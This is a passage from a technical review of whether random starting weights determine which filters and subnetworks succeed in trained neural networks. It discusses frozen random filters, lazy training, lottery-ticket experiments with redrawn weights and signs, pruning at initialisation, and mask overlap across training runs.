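With enough random filters to combine, training the filters themselves brought no benefit. On CIFAR-10, with 128 spatial filters per original one, the frozen version did slightly better than the unmodified, fully trained network (91.9% against 91.6%). Gavrikov and Keuper think that restricting the network to combinations of random filters prevents overfitting.

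The network still had to learn its filters. We could merge each pair of layers into one ordinary spatial layer, whose filters would differ from all the random ones. Training built these filters by adjusting the weights in the sums. In standard networks, a ReLU and a normalisation step usually come between the two layers, so the merge is not exact.

Larger filters were harder to build from random ones. For filters of up to 9 × 9 pixels, the gap between frozen and trained filters grew with filter size, and closing it took more combinations. Large trained filters vary mainly at their centres, while sums of random filters vary equally everywhere. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore suspect that drawing larger random weights near the centre would remove much of the gap.

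Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, split each layer into spatial filters that each act on one channel and a 1 × 1 layer that mixes the channels. When they trained only the mixing layers, the networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, and the gap closed as the networks became wider. Training only the spatial filters, with random mixing, gave far worse results.

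Cazenavette and colleagues liken the random filters to lottery tickets that a wide enough network can learn to exploit. Their controls suggest that variety matters more than luck. When every channel used the same nine random filters, accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped further with filters that average neighbouring pixels, and the network failed almost completely with filters that pass on only a single pixel. The researchers attribute the first drop to the narrower range of spatial frequencies that shared filters cover. That can't be the whole reason, since nine random 3 × 3 arrays can be combined into any other 3 × 3 array. Sharing filters probably also makes the network harder to train.

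Trained spatial filters also seem to be largely interchangeable. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, found that networks do well with frozen spatial filters taken from models trained on other datasets. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reduces the thousands of filters in such networks to eight patterns. Networks that use only these eight as frozen spatial filters exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaces the patterns with mathematical formulas and reports 82.5% accuracy for a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, about 0.25% below the original network.

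These eight patterns are not random draws, and the version with formulas also copies the position of each pattern from a trained network. The results therefore do not show that random initialisation produces good filters or puts them in good positions. They suggest that the small spatial arrays contain little information about a particular task, and that most of that information is in the weights that combine the arrays.

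### When training hardly moves the filters

In the experiments above, the researchers froze the filters. Ordinary training can also leave the filters almost unchanged if the network is very wide. Suppose a network with n filters computes f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), where each aⱼ is +1 or −1. If all the filters contribute equally to changing the output by 1, each has to change its response by only 1/√n, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. That is 0.1 for 100 filters, 0.01 for 10,000 and 0.001 for a million.

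If the responses start at around 1, a filter in the largest of these networks hardly turns and stays active on nearly the same inputs. We can then approximate the trained network as f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√n) Σ aⱼ (Δwⱼ·x), where f₀ is the untrained network, Δwⱼ is the change in filter j, and the sum covers only the filters that were active on x before training. This is again a model with fixed random features, but each filter has d adjustable numbers instead of one. Researchers call this lazy training, or the neural tangent kernel regime.

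How far filters move from their starting values depends on how large the starting weights and the output scale are compared with the change the task requires, not on width alone. If we divide the sum of n filter outputs by n instead of √n, each filter has to change its response by about 1, however many filters there are, so the filters move a long way even in a very wide network.

In the lazy regime, each filter contributes very little to what the network learns, so removing any one of a million filters changes almost nothing. The starting weights still determine which features are available, but with so many filters, different seeds provide nearly the same features. This fits neither the idea of lucky filters nor the idea of a small winning subnetwork.

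Lazy training also has much the same limits as random features. Malach and colleagues point out that many proofs that wide networks can learn by gradient descent rely on this kind of analysis, which cannot explain how a network could efficiently learn even a single ReLU neuron. One filter can do what a vast number of fixed filters can't if training can turn it to the right direction.

### Where selection could be enough

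Selection from fixed random filters is most plausible for filters with few weights, such as a 3 × 3 filter applied to one channel, and even then the next layer has to combine the selected filters. It is less plausible for a filter with 576 weights, which starts nearly perpendicular to every feature the task needs. If such a filter matters after training, it has almost certainly changed, and its initial weights can have given it at most a head start.

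Researchers could check this layer by layer. They could take the filters that matter most in a trained network, reset them to their starting values, freeze them and retrain only the weights that combine their responses. They could then do the same with an equal number of unimportant filters from the same layer. If both groups did equally well, the important filters' starting values were no more useful without training than the others', though they might still have been better starting points for training. The answer may differ between layers. Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier work in which some whole convolutional layers could be reset to their random starting values after training with little loss of accuracy, and deeper networks had more such layers.

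## Does a winning subnetwork survive when its starting weights are redrawn?

If a winning subnetwork succeeds because of lucky starting weights, it should lose its advantage when those weights are redrawn under the same mask. Frankle and Carbin found roughly this on MNIST. When other groups repeated the test on larger networks, new weights often did just as well as the originals, and researchers took several years to work out why.

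A ticket consists of a number of kept weights in each layer, a particular set of connections, and a starting value for each connection. The usual controls replace some of these with random choices:

| Network | Number kept per layer | Connections | Starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning ticket | From pruning | From pruning | Original |
| Redrawn ticket | From pruning | From pruning | New |
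| Shuffled mask | From pruning | Random | Original |
| Random mask, same share per layer | From pruning | Random | New |
| Small dense network | All, in narrower layers | All | New |

Shuffling the mask is nearly the same test as drawing a random mask, because all the starting weights in a layer come from one distribution and a random selection of the old ones is no better than a new draw. If a ticket outperforms its redrawn copy, the starting values matter, at least in combination with that mask. If the redrawn copy outperforms a shuffled mask, the choice of connections matters too. Comparing the ticket with a small dense network that has the same number of weights shows whether sparsity helps.

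### The dispute over redrawn weights

The standard way to shrink a network is to train it, remove the least important filters and continue training from the remaining weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) questioned this method in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. They kept the smaller architecture but gave it new random weights. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 without its smallest filters reached 72.29% accuracy with the standard method. With new weights, it reached 72.55% after the usual number of epochs and 72.91% when they trained it for longer, using the computation saved by its smaller size.

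One group of researchers concluded that pruning is useful mainly because it finds good layer sizes. In five runs on VGG-16, one pruning method always kept all 128 filters in the fourth layer and between about 45 and 51 of the 512 in the eleventh. The random seed had little effect on how many filters each layer kept, though these counts don't show whether it affected which ones.

*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about trained weights for filter pruning. In *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020), the accuracy of a small pruned MobileNetV2 dropped from 70.4% to 69.0% when it was trained from new weights, perhaps because a pruned MobileNet, unlike pruned VGGs and ResNets, has no spare capacity. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) removed channels at random and found that new weights worked at least as well as trained ones. Trained weights contain whatever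 the network has learned, so even a clear advantage for them would not show that the original random weights were lucky.

Liu and colleagues also ran the test that bears on luck, resetting the pruned networks to their original starting weights and comparing these with new ones. They did this at two learning rates (the size of the training steps at the start), on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Removed | Original, rate 0.1 | Redrawn, rate 0.1 | Original, rate 0.01 | Redrawn, rate 0.01 |
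|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Whole filters | 93.62% | 93.60% | 92.65% | 92.67% |
| ResNet-56 | Whole filters | 92.78% | 92.90% | 89.75% | 89.81% |
| VGG-16 | 80% of single weights | 93.74% | 93.72% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| VGG-16 | 95% of single weights | 93.18% | 93.05% | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% of single weights | 91.83% | 91.69% | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 95% of single weights | 88.75% | 88.59% | 87.76% | 87.20% |

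For single weights, the original values helped only at the lower rate. For whole filters, they helped at neither.

The filter rows are the most direct evidence in this literature on whether winning *filters* owe their success to their starting weights. Removing whole filters leaves an ordinary, narrower network. By permutation symmetry, the original positions of the kept filters don't matter, so the redrawn ticket, the random mask and the small dense network are equivalent. The choice of filters can therefore help only through their starting weights, and in these rows it didn't help.

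However, the test was easy. The pruned networks in these rows came within 0.4 percentage points of the full ones, so almost any set of filters may have been good enough.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) replied that Liu and colleagues had not pruned far enough. On VGG-19, redrawn tickets matched the full network until 80% of the weights were gone (about 4 million left), which was as far as the earlier data for that comparison went. Beyond that, their accuracy fell steadily, while tickets with their original starting weights kept their accuracy until 99% were gone (about 200,000 left). On a ResNet-18 with 75 times fewer weights than VGG-19, redrawn tickets fell behind much sooner.

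These results came from runs with warmup, the gradual rise in learning rate that Frankle and Carbin had already needed to find tickets on VGG-19. Without warmup, tickets did no better on either network than the same subnetworks with redrawn starting weights. So the two groups did not really contradict each other, but the effect of the learning rate still had to be explained.

### Why the learning rate matters

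Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, repeated the comparison for many networks and learning rates. One of them was ResNet-20, which has only 270,000 weights. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.005, first with the 78 epochs of Frankle and Carbin's experiments and then with the more usual 160:

| Epochs | Full network | Ticket | Redrawn ticket |
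|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, winning tickets also clearly outperformed the same subnetworks with redrawn starting weights, as Frankle and Carbin had found on VGG-19. At 0.1, the advantage disappeared. The full ResNet-20 reached over 92% accuracy at this higher rate, and both kinds of subnetwork fell well short of that.

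Ma and colleagues conclude that many reported tickets won because the full network was badly trained and therefore easy to match. They propose a stricter definition, under which a ticket must match the full network at its best learning rate and beat both the same subnetwork with redrawn weights, trained at any rate, and a small dense network. No network they tested clearly passed, though MobileNet-v1 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 came close.

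Bad training can't fully explain the ticket's advantage, though. With 8.6% of its weights kept, a ResNet-20 ticket scored 89.4% when Ma and colleagues did all the training at a learning rate of 0.01. It scored 87.3% when they used 0.1, even though the higher rate improved the full network by two points. At this size (23,000 weights), the low-rate ticket met their requirement of beating redrawn weights at every rate, so keeping the original values was better than redrawing them.

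The larger networks in Liu and colleagues' table gave different results. Redrawn weights trained at a learning rate of 0.1 beat original weights trained at 0.01 in every row, so the original values helped only when the learning rate was poorly chosen. Even after losing 95% of its weights, the VGG-16 in the table had about 700,000 left for the same ten classes.

After training at a low learning rate, a network's largest weights still partly match those it started with. Ma and colleagues took the largest 10% of a ticket's starting weights and counted how many were also among the largest 10% after the full network had trained. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. At low learning rates, the overlap was above 10% for the original weights but not for redrawn ones. At high rates, it was near 10% for both. Small training steps leave large weights large, so pruning by size keeps them. Ma and colleagues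 regard this overlap as a symptom of poor training, since a well-trained network should depend little on its starting weights.

The warmup results point to another explanation. Warmup made the full VGG-19 more accurate and also allowed tickets to win. Large steps at the start of training may themselves do damage by pushing the pruned network's weights off the path they followed inside the full network.

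Redrawing a ticket's starting weights may do no harm at high learning rates because the ticket has already lost whatever those weights gave it. Frankle and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared how a ticket's weights moved when it trained alone with how the same weights moved within the full network. In ResNet-18 without warmup, the two movements were at right angles, and a shuffled mask gave the same result. In the MNIST network, where tickets win without warmup, the ticket stayed closer to its original path than a shuffled mask did. Rewinding also made the ResNet-18 tickets win again.

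### Signs and sizes

Redrawing gives every weight a new size and a new sign. Zhou and colleagues found in 2019 that changing the sizes harmed winning subnetworks much less than changing the signs. The only useful information a kept weight retains from the starting draw would then be its sign.

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, tested signs at a much larger scale, on ResNet-50 and ImageNet with 10% of the weights kept. They took masks from three methods that begin with a dense network or use information from one during training. AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only some of them, RiGL keeps swapping connections in and out, and STR gradually shrinks weights to zero. They then trained the sparse networks again under the finished masks, from different starting weights:

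| Starting weights under the finished mask | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (result of the method itself) | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.70% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| New random weights | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

Giving the weights the right signs recovered all the lost accuracy, while the right sizes recovered almost none. Without the right signs, the learned masks helped little. A completely random mask with the same number of weights reached 71.56% accuracy, better than two of the three learned masks with new weights.

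However, these signs came from training rather than from the original draw. About half of the kept weights ended with the opposite sign to the one they started with, as we would expect if starting and final signs were unrelated. Much of the flipping happened in the first ten epochs. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) found similar timing. Most of the weights in the final mask had settled on a sign by the end of the warmup, and most of the later corrections came while the whole network was training. At this scale, then, the dense network learns early in training what a sparse network needs in its starting weights.

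Gadhikar and colleagues use a single ReLU neuron with one input to explain why training a sparse network has difficulty finding the right signs for its weights. Suppose the correct output is max(0, x), and the neuron starts with an incoming weight of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. For x = 1 it is inactive and gets no training signal. For x = −1 it outputs 0.25 instead of 0, so training shrinks both weights. The incoming weight can approach zero but never cross it, because a neuron with an incoming weight of zero is inactive for every input. With one input, the neuron succeeds only if both weights start positive, which happens in one random start out of four.

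Suppose the neuron also has a second input, unrelated to the answer, with an incoming weight of 0.5. For the inputs (1, 2) it receives −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 and is active. It outputs 0.25, but the answer is 1, so the correction pushes the first weight up, towards and eventually past zero. Pruning can then remove the second weight, which contributed nothing to the final function but allowed the first weight to recover from its negative starting value.

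In this account, large networks train well because their surplus weights help the others recover from a wrong start, whereas the lottery view is that large networks are more likely to contain weights that started right. The proof covers only one neuron, and extra inputs don't help a neuron whose outgoing weight has the wrong sign. Gadhikar and colleagues' method, Sign-In, handles some of those cases by writing each weight as a product of two trainable numbers. On ImageNet it raised the random mask's accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%, still far below what the learned signs achieve.

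### Masks chosen before training

If the starting weights decided the winners, a good enough method should be able to identify them before training. SNIP, one of the best-known methods for this, runs a batch of examples through the untrained network and scores each weight w by |w · ∂L/∂w|, where L is the loss. This score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight alone were set to zero. GraSP and SynFlow use similar scores but replace the loss with other objectives.

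These methods beat random pruning. However, *Recent Advances on Neural Network Pruning at Initialization* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes how two groups randomly shuffled such masks within each layer and found that the trained networks did just as well. The scores were useful for setting how many weights to keep in each layer, but not for choosing which ones.

Scoring weights one at a time can lead a method to keep the wrong ones. Suppose three weights contribute 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1 to an output, for a total of 0.2, and the correct output is 0.1. With half the squared error as the loss, their SNIP scores are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01. If we can keep only one, SNIP keeps the first, and the output is wrong by 0.5. Keeping the third would have given the correct output. The first weight was useful only while the second cancelled most of its contribution. When a method removes 98% of a network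 in one go, nearly every score depends on other weights that are removed at the same time.

Arora and Teuscher (2025) show in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that pruning methods such as SNIP and GraSP often fail even at their own objectives. On an untrained VGG-16, masks from SNIP and GraSP usually scored worse on those methods' own measures than masks from iterative pruning, which was not designed to optimise them.

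Their alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, chooses all the weights together. It trains a mask over frozen weights, much as Zhou and colleagues did, but aims to make the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the full one. With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, or about 3,900, the methods compare as follows on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Total training, including the search | Shuffling the mask hurts |
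|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 62.59% | 160 epochs | No |
| SNIP | 67.73% | 160 epochs | No |
| SynFlow | 70.18% | 161 epochs | No |
| Gem-Miner | 77.89% | 320 epochs | Yes |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 80.26% | 320 epochs | Yes |
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 80.90% | 3,058 epochs | Yes |

Gem-Miner (2022) also searches for whole masks, so joint selection seems to make the difference. It can still do worse than iterative pruning. With 10% of ResNet-50's weights kept, Concrete Ticket Search reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageNet, while iterative pruning reached 71.3%.

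In these runs, the search on ResNet-20 began only after seven and a half epochs of ordinary training. Arora and Teuscher therefore also tested a version that searches the untouched random weights. Performance fell when they shuffled its masks or redrew the weights, especially in very sparse networks. So a mask can suit one particular set of random weights even before training changes them.

As with iterative pruning, that does not show that the initial draw was lucky, since the search could presumably fit a mask to any other random weights. SNIP's failure and Concrete Ticket Search's success together suggest that whether a weight is worth keeping depends on which others are kept, as in the subset sums behind the strong tickets.

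### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* included a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, and found that it behaves differently. The study trained an ordinary and a Bayesian version of every architecture. In the Bayesian version, each weight is a normal distribution with a trainable mean and spread. The study pruned the networks in 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, down to about 1.2% of the weights, and compared tickets with redrawn weights and with three kinds of shuffled mask.

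In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, winning subnetworks did best with their original starting weights, but came close when those weights were redrawn. Subnetworks whose masks were shuffled within each layer also came close. The advantage disappeared when the kept weights were spread evenly over the layers or shuffled across the entire network. Most of the advantage therefore came from how many weights pruning kept in each layer. Which connections it kept mattered a little, since redrawn weights did slightly better than shuffled masks.

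In ViT-tiny, every control performed badly. Redrawing the starting weights hurt performance about as much as shuffling the mask, so neither the mask nor the original weights helped without the other. This held for both the Bayesian and the ordinary versions.

The study suggests that convolution is the reason. A transformer has to learn the structure that convolution builds in, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. This explanation is plausible but untested. A transformer trained on few images could be more sensitive to its starting weights for other reasons, and the main comparison used a single learning rate, which is a weakness given the ResNet-20 results. Redrawing the same transformer's weights at several learning rates, and with ten times as many images, would show whether the dependence comes from the architecture or the shortage of data.

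### When redrawing hurts, and a harder test for filters

Network size and sparsity matter mainly because they determine how many weights are left for the task. With 8.6% of its weights, VGG-16 still has about 1.3 million, and Ma and colleagues found that winning tickets and redrawn weights differed by less than half a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 has 23,000 weights at the same sparsity, and keeping their original starting values clearly helped. Redrawing lowers accuracy even in a large network once enough weights are removed, as it did in VGG-19 when more than 80% were gone.

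The second condition is a small learning rate, at least early in training, because the original weights can help only if the ticket's training still depends on them. This seems to be the harder condition to meet on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues found no clear tickets there with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 at any learning rate they tried, even though neither network has much excess capacity for that dataset.

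For whole filters, the missing experiment is one with severe pruning. Researchers would keep the most important tenth of the filters in every layer of a network, reset them to their starting weights, and train the pruned network again. They would also train 200 ordinary networks of the same narrow shape from new random weights, tuning the learning rate separately for the reset and ordinary networks, and then rank the reset network against the 200. Repeating this for 20 seeds would give 20 ranks.

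Most studies compare a ticket with the *average* redrawn network, which can miss a small advantage. Ranking the reset network among 200 redrawn ones also shows how lucky its starting weights were. If reset networks usually land in the top 5%, the winning filters started with unusually good weights, and there is no mask on individual weights to confound the result. On the lottery view, filters from a network four times as wide should rank higher still. If the ranks are spread evenly from 1 to 201, the starting weights of filters that win in a large network give no advantage in a small one.

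## Do two runs from the same starting weights keep the same subnetwork?

We can test whether the starting weights determine the mask by training two networks from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the training examples, then pruning both and comparing their masks. The masks should be identical if the starting weights alone determine which weights matter, and should overlap no more than random masks if the starting weights have no influence. Redrawing a ticket's starting weights doesn't answer this question, because it only tests whether the finished mask works without them.

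### How much random masks overlap

Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights and each of two random masks keeps 100. Each weight in the first mask has a one in ten chance of being in the second, so the masks share 10 weights on average. Those 10 weights are 1% of the layer, 10% of each mask, and about 5% of the 190 weights that at least one mask keeps. An overlap of 5% is therefore about what chance predicts if it is a share of the weights kept by at least one mask, but only half what chance predicts if it is a share of each mask.

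| Share of weights kept | Shared, as % of all weights | As % of each mask | As % of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 2% | 1.0% |

The overlap of two random masks varies around these averages, and varies more in small layers. If a layer has 150 weights and each mask keeps 15, two masks share 1.5 weights on average, but about one pair in 22 shares four or more, which is at least 27% of each mask.

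### Five starts with five runs each

Grosse and Backes (2020) tested this in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* For each network, they drew five sets of starting weights and ran iterative pruning five times from each set, letting the data order and other randomness in training vary. This gave 10 pairs of masks per set of starting weights and 50 in total. They trained a small convolutional network (two convolutional layers with 6 and 16 filters, then three fully connected layers) on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 15 epochs.

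The plots show overlap as a percentage of the weights each mask keeps. For masks that keep half the weights, the overlap expected by chance is therefore 50%. It would be 33% as a percentage of the union of the two masks.

The sizes of the smaller masks are less clear. The main text gives 80%, 95% and 98% as the shares of weights removed from the three networks, but the captions give 80%, 90% and 90%. The chance baselines are around 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which don't fully match either list. They would fit masks that keep 10%, 5% and 2% of the weights, which are the sizes we get if we number the pruning rounds from zero.

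| Network | Chance | Middle layers, randomness free | Middle layers, randomness partly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 5–15% | about 30–60% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0–12% | 5–45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | 0–5%, a few at 7% | 2.5–25% |

When randomness was not controlled, masks from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than they would by chance, and about as much as masks from different starting weights. Some pairs overlapped by 26% in the first layer on Fashion-MNIST, but that layer has only 150 weights, so we should expect two or three such pairs out of 50 by chance.

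For each set of starting weights, Grosse and Backes also counted the weights that none of the five masks kept. If each mask kept a random half of the weights, all five would leave out 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of them, and they found 2% to 3%. With 80% of weights removed, five random masks would all leave out 33%, and they found about 30%.

Taken at face value, these results mean that the starting weights had no detectable effect on which weights survived. Grosse and Backes conclude that an untrained network has a distribution of capable subnetworks and each training run selects one of them.

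### Reasons for caution

Two other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this. Grosse and Backes computed the rank correlation between a ticket's starting weights and its final weights. In the small networks, it scattered around zero when they left randomness uncontrolled, but mostly lay between 0.65 and 1 when they partly fixed it. This correlation compares a run's final weights with its own starting weights, so it shouldn't depend on whether other runs used the same data order.

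With randomness partly fixed, masks from the same starting weights also overlapped more than chance when the networks had learned different datasets. In the fourth layer, the overlap was 7.5% to 15%, against 5% expected by chance. If shared starting weights increase the overlap between networks trained on different pictures, they should also increase it between networks trained on the same pictures in a different order.

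Perhaps the small networks in the main experiment did not share their starting weights, or something else changed between the two sets of runs. Grosse and Backes do not specify which randomness they fixed, so it is hard to tell. The near-chance overlap for ResNet-18 is more believable because the discrepancy there is much smaller, with the correlation in most layers rising only from about 0 to about 0.1. That overlap also fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that, at high learning rates, the weights that are largest after training are hardly more likely than others to have started large.

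Another limit is that fifteen epochs is a short training run for a ResNet. The small networks also lost accuracy after the second round of pruning, so many of the masks compared were not winning tickets. Grosse and Backes did not reorder the filters before comparing masks. They argue that because no two tickets gave identical outputs, the tickets are not reordered copies of one network, but different outputs rule out only exact copies.

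The masks also select individual weights, and two runs could rely on the same filters while keeping different weights inside them, but the results limit this possibility. Suppose both masks keep 10% of a layer's weights, all in the same half of its filters. Each of those filters then keeps 20% of its weights, so two masks that are otherwise random would share 20% of their kept weights instead of 10%. An overlap at chance level therefore suggests that the kept weights were not concentrated in the same few filters.

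### When data order stops mattering

Linear mode connectivity, which means that there is almost no barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, offers a test that does not need masks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used it to find out when a network stops being sensitive to data order:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
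2. Finish training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images.
3. Measure the barrier between the trained copies at 30 evenly spaced points, using the error rate instead of the loss.

They call the network stable from step k if the barrier is below 2 percentage points. For example, if both copies have an error of 8% and the worst point between them has an error of 9%, the barrier is 1 point. If the worst point has an error of 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, the barrier is 82 points.

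The straight line between the two runs' weights pairs filters by position, so a low loss barrier along it also suggests that most filters took the same roles in both runs. A high barrier can have causes other than filters taking different roles.

| Network and dataset | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | step 500 |
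| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20% of training) | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16% of training) | epoch 6 |

Only LeNet was stable from its starting weights: its error rose by less than one point. When the larger networks split at the start, the error between the copies rose to the level of guessing. LeNet's result is another reason to doubt that small networks show no overlap at all, although LeNet here is fully connected and the task is easier.

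Copies that split later in training have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result even if the network itself had not changed. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after every split, and the results were practically the same.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the starting weights and the first fifth of training together determine which of many separate solutions training reaches, but the starting weights alone do not.

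### Why this led to rewinding

Iterative magnitude pruning takes a mask from one training run and applies it in the next, which uses a different data order. If the network is unstable, the next run may reach a different solution that the mask doesn't suit. Frankle and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. When reset to their starting weights, a standard ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights remaining fell 3.2 percentage points short, and a VGG-16 with 1.5% remaining fell 2.8 points short. They did no better than networks with random masks or redrawn starting weights.

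Rewinding the surviving weights to their values at step k solved the problem, starting at about the same k at which the pruned networks became stable. Lower learning rates and warmup, which had already made some failing tickets work, also made the pruned networks stable from the start.

No rewinding point tested worked for a ResNet-20 with less than 13.4% of its weights or a VGG-16 with less than 1.2%. Rewinding also changes the claim about luck, because a rewound network starts from weights that training has already shaped. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks winning tickets for that reason.

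### The same start with and without its own mask

Evci and colleagues, who found that tickets relearn the solution they came from, also ran an experiment that separates the starting weights from the mask. They kept 5% of the weights of a small convolutional network on MNIST and trained it five times under the same mask. They then measured how often two of the five trained networks gave different answers on test images:

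| Starting weights under the mask | Disagreement between runs |
|---|---|
| The original ones, shared by all five runs | 0.43% |
| One new random draw, shared by all five runs | 3.16% |
| A different random draw for each run | 3.52% |

Runs that shared both the mask and a random start disagreed almost as often as runs that shared only the mask. Only the original weights, which had produced the mask, led to nearly the same function each time. Networks retrained from those weights had no barrier on the line between them and the pruned network that supplied the mask, while networks trained from new random weights did.

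The same starting weights can almost determine the outcome or leave it undetermined, depending on which other weights are present. This is partly because the mask had already removed the weights that were small at the end of training, so the ticket started closer to the earlier solution than the redrawn networks did (a distance of 13.6 versus 17.5).

### How early the mask settles

Grosse and Backes stopped after 15 epochs because You and colleagues had reported in 2019 that winning tickets emerge early in training. But a mask that stops changing early in one run can still differ from the final mask of another run. To find out when the mask is determined, we would have to copy a network at different steps, train the copies from each step on different data orders, and find the earliest step from which the copies end up with the same mask.

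The stability results give the closest available estimate of when the masks settle, at about 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50. The earlier points found for pruned networks are less relevant, because those networks already have their masks. The masks may settle later than the stability results suggest, because low error along the line between two networks doesn't guarantee that they would rank their weights in the same order.

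### Changing a single bit

Changing the data order is a fairly large disturbance, since the two runs differ from the first batch, but much smaller disturbances can have similar effects. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, which is about 0.000000004 for a weight of 0.05. They kept everything else the same, including the data order, and still got a substantially different trained network. This explains why data order, random changes to the images and rounding errors all cause similar amounts of variation, since each changes the weights slightly and training magnifies the change.

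In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this sensitivity fades. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with identical data and fully repeatable arithmetic, and disturbed one copy's weights once. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the trained networks. After only 0.5% of training, the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the starting weights had any effect. A wider, shallower network and a longer warmup both reduced the sensitivity at the start, but even together they did not remove it.

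Kwok and colleagues then reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers at all. If the disturbance had only moved the same features to different neurons, reordering should have helped, as it does for networks from different seeds. They conclude that the two networks had learned different functions, though they acknowledge that a better matching method might find an order that theirs missed. This evidence suggests that small disturbances change more than which neurons learn which features.

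Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, come closest to testing which neurons survive training. They trained a small VGG-12 with 12,036 weights on MNIST, with half the training labels deliberately wrong. During training, the weights of several neurons in the last hidden layer shrank almost to zero. Across a grid of starting points, Ly and Gong found 1,772 different sets of such neurons.

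They then took one set of starting weights, fixed the data order, and trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by smaller and smaller amounts. The share of pairs with different outcomes stayed constant as the difference shrank over ten orders of magnitude, although we would normally expect it to fall. When the starting weights differed only by single-bit changes, the outcomes differed in 47.7% of pairs.

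Ly and Gong explain this with "riddled" basins. The basin of an outcome is the set of all starting points that lead to it. In a riddled basin, every point has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to other outcomes, so knowing the starting weights more precisely does not make the outcome predictable. They show that a network with two hidden neurons meets the known conditions for riddled basins. They have no proof for deep networks, but they found signs consistent with riddled basins in about 500,000 trained networks, including ResNets and the language model BERT.

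A pair of runs counts towards the 47.7% even if only one neuron vanished in one run and survived in the other. In the remaining 52.3% of pairs, exactly the same neurons vanished, which would be very rare if the outcomes were independent draws spread over hundreds of sets. However, the chosen starting point was unusually close to one of the outcomes, and the neurons that vanish in that outcome started near zero. Both percentages could be quite different for a more typical start.

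The choice of neurons also had a limited effect on the networks' outputs. Two trained networks gave different answers on about 2.9% of inputs, and nearly all the networks on the grid classified about 97.6% of test images correctly. At smaller learning rates the outcomes became reproducible, but training worked less well in most set-ups. In the experiments with redrawn weights, the original starting values also mattered most at low learning rates.

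### What data order can and cannot do

The symmetry argument implies that data order alone cannot single out a filter. The results above are compatible with this, because data order can still affect which random starting differences between filters grow.

For one set of starting weights, let Pⱼ be the share of data orders for which filter j ends up among the filters that matter. Symmetry implies only that Pⱼ, averaged over many random starts, is the same for every filter. Each Pⱼ is 0 or 1 if the starting weights fully determine which filters matter, and equals q, the share of filters kept, if they have no effect.

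Two runs from the same starting weights both keep filter j with probability Pⱼ², so their expected overlap o, as a share of the mask, is the average of Pⱼ² divided by q. The starting weights therefore account for a share (o − q) / (1 − q) of the variation in outcomes. This share is 0 when the overlap is at chance level and 1 when the masks are identical.

### Repeating the test with whole filters

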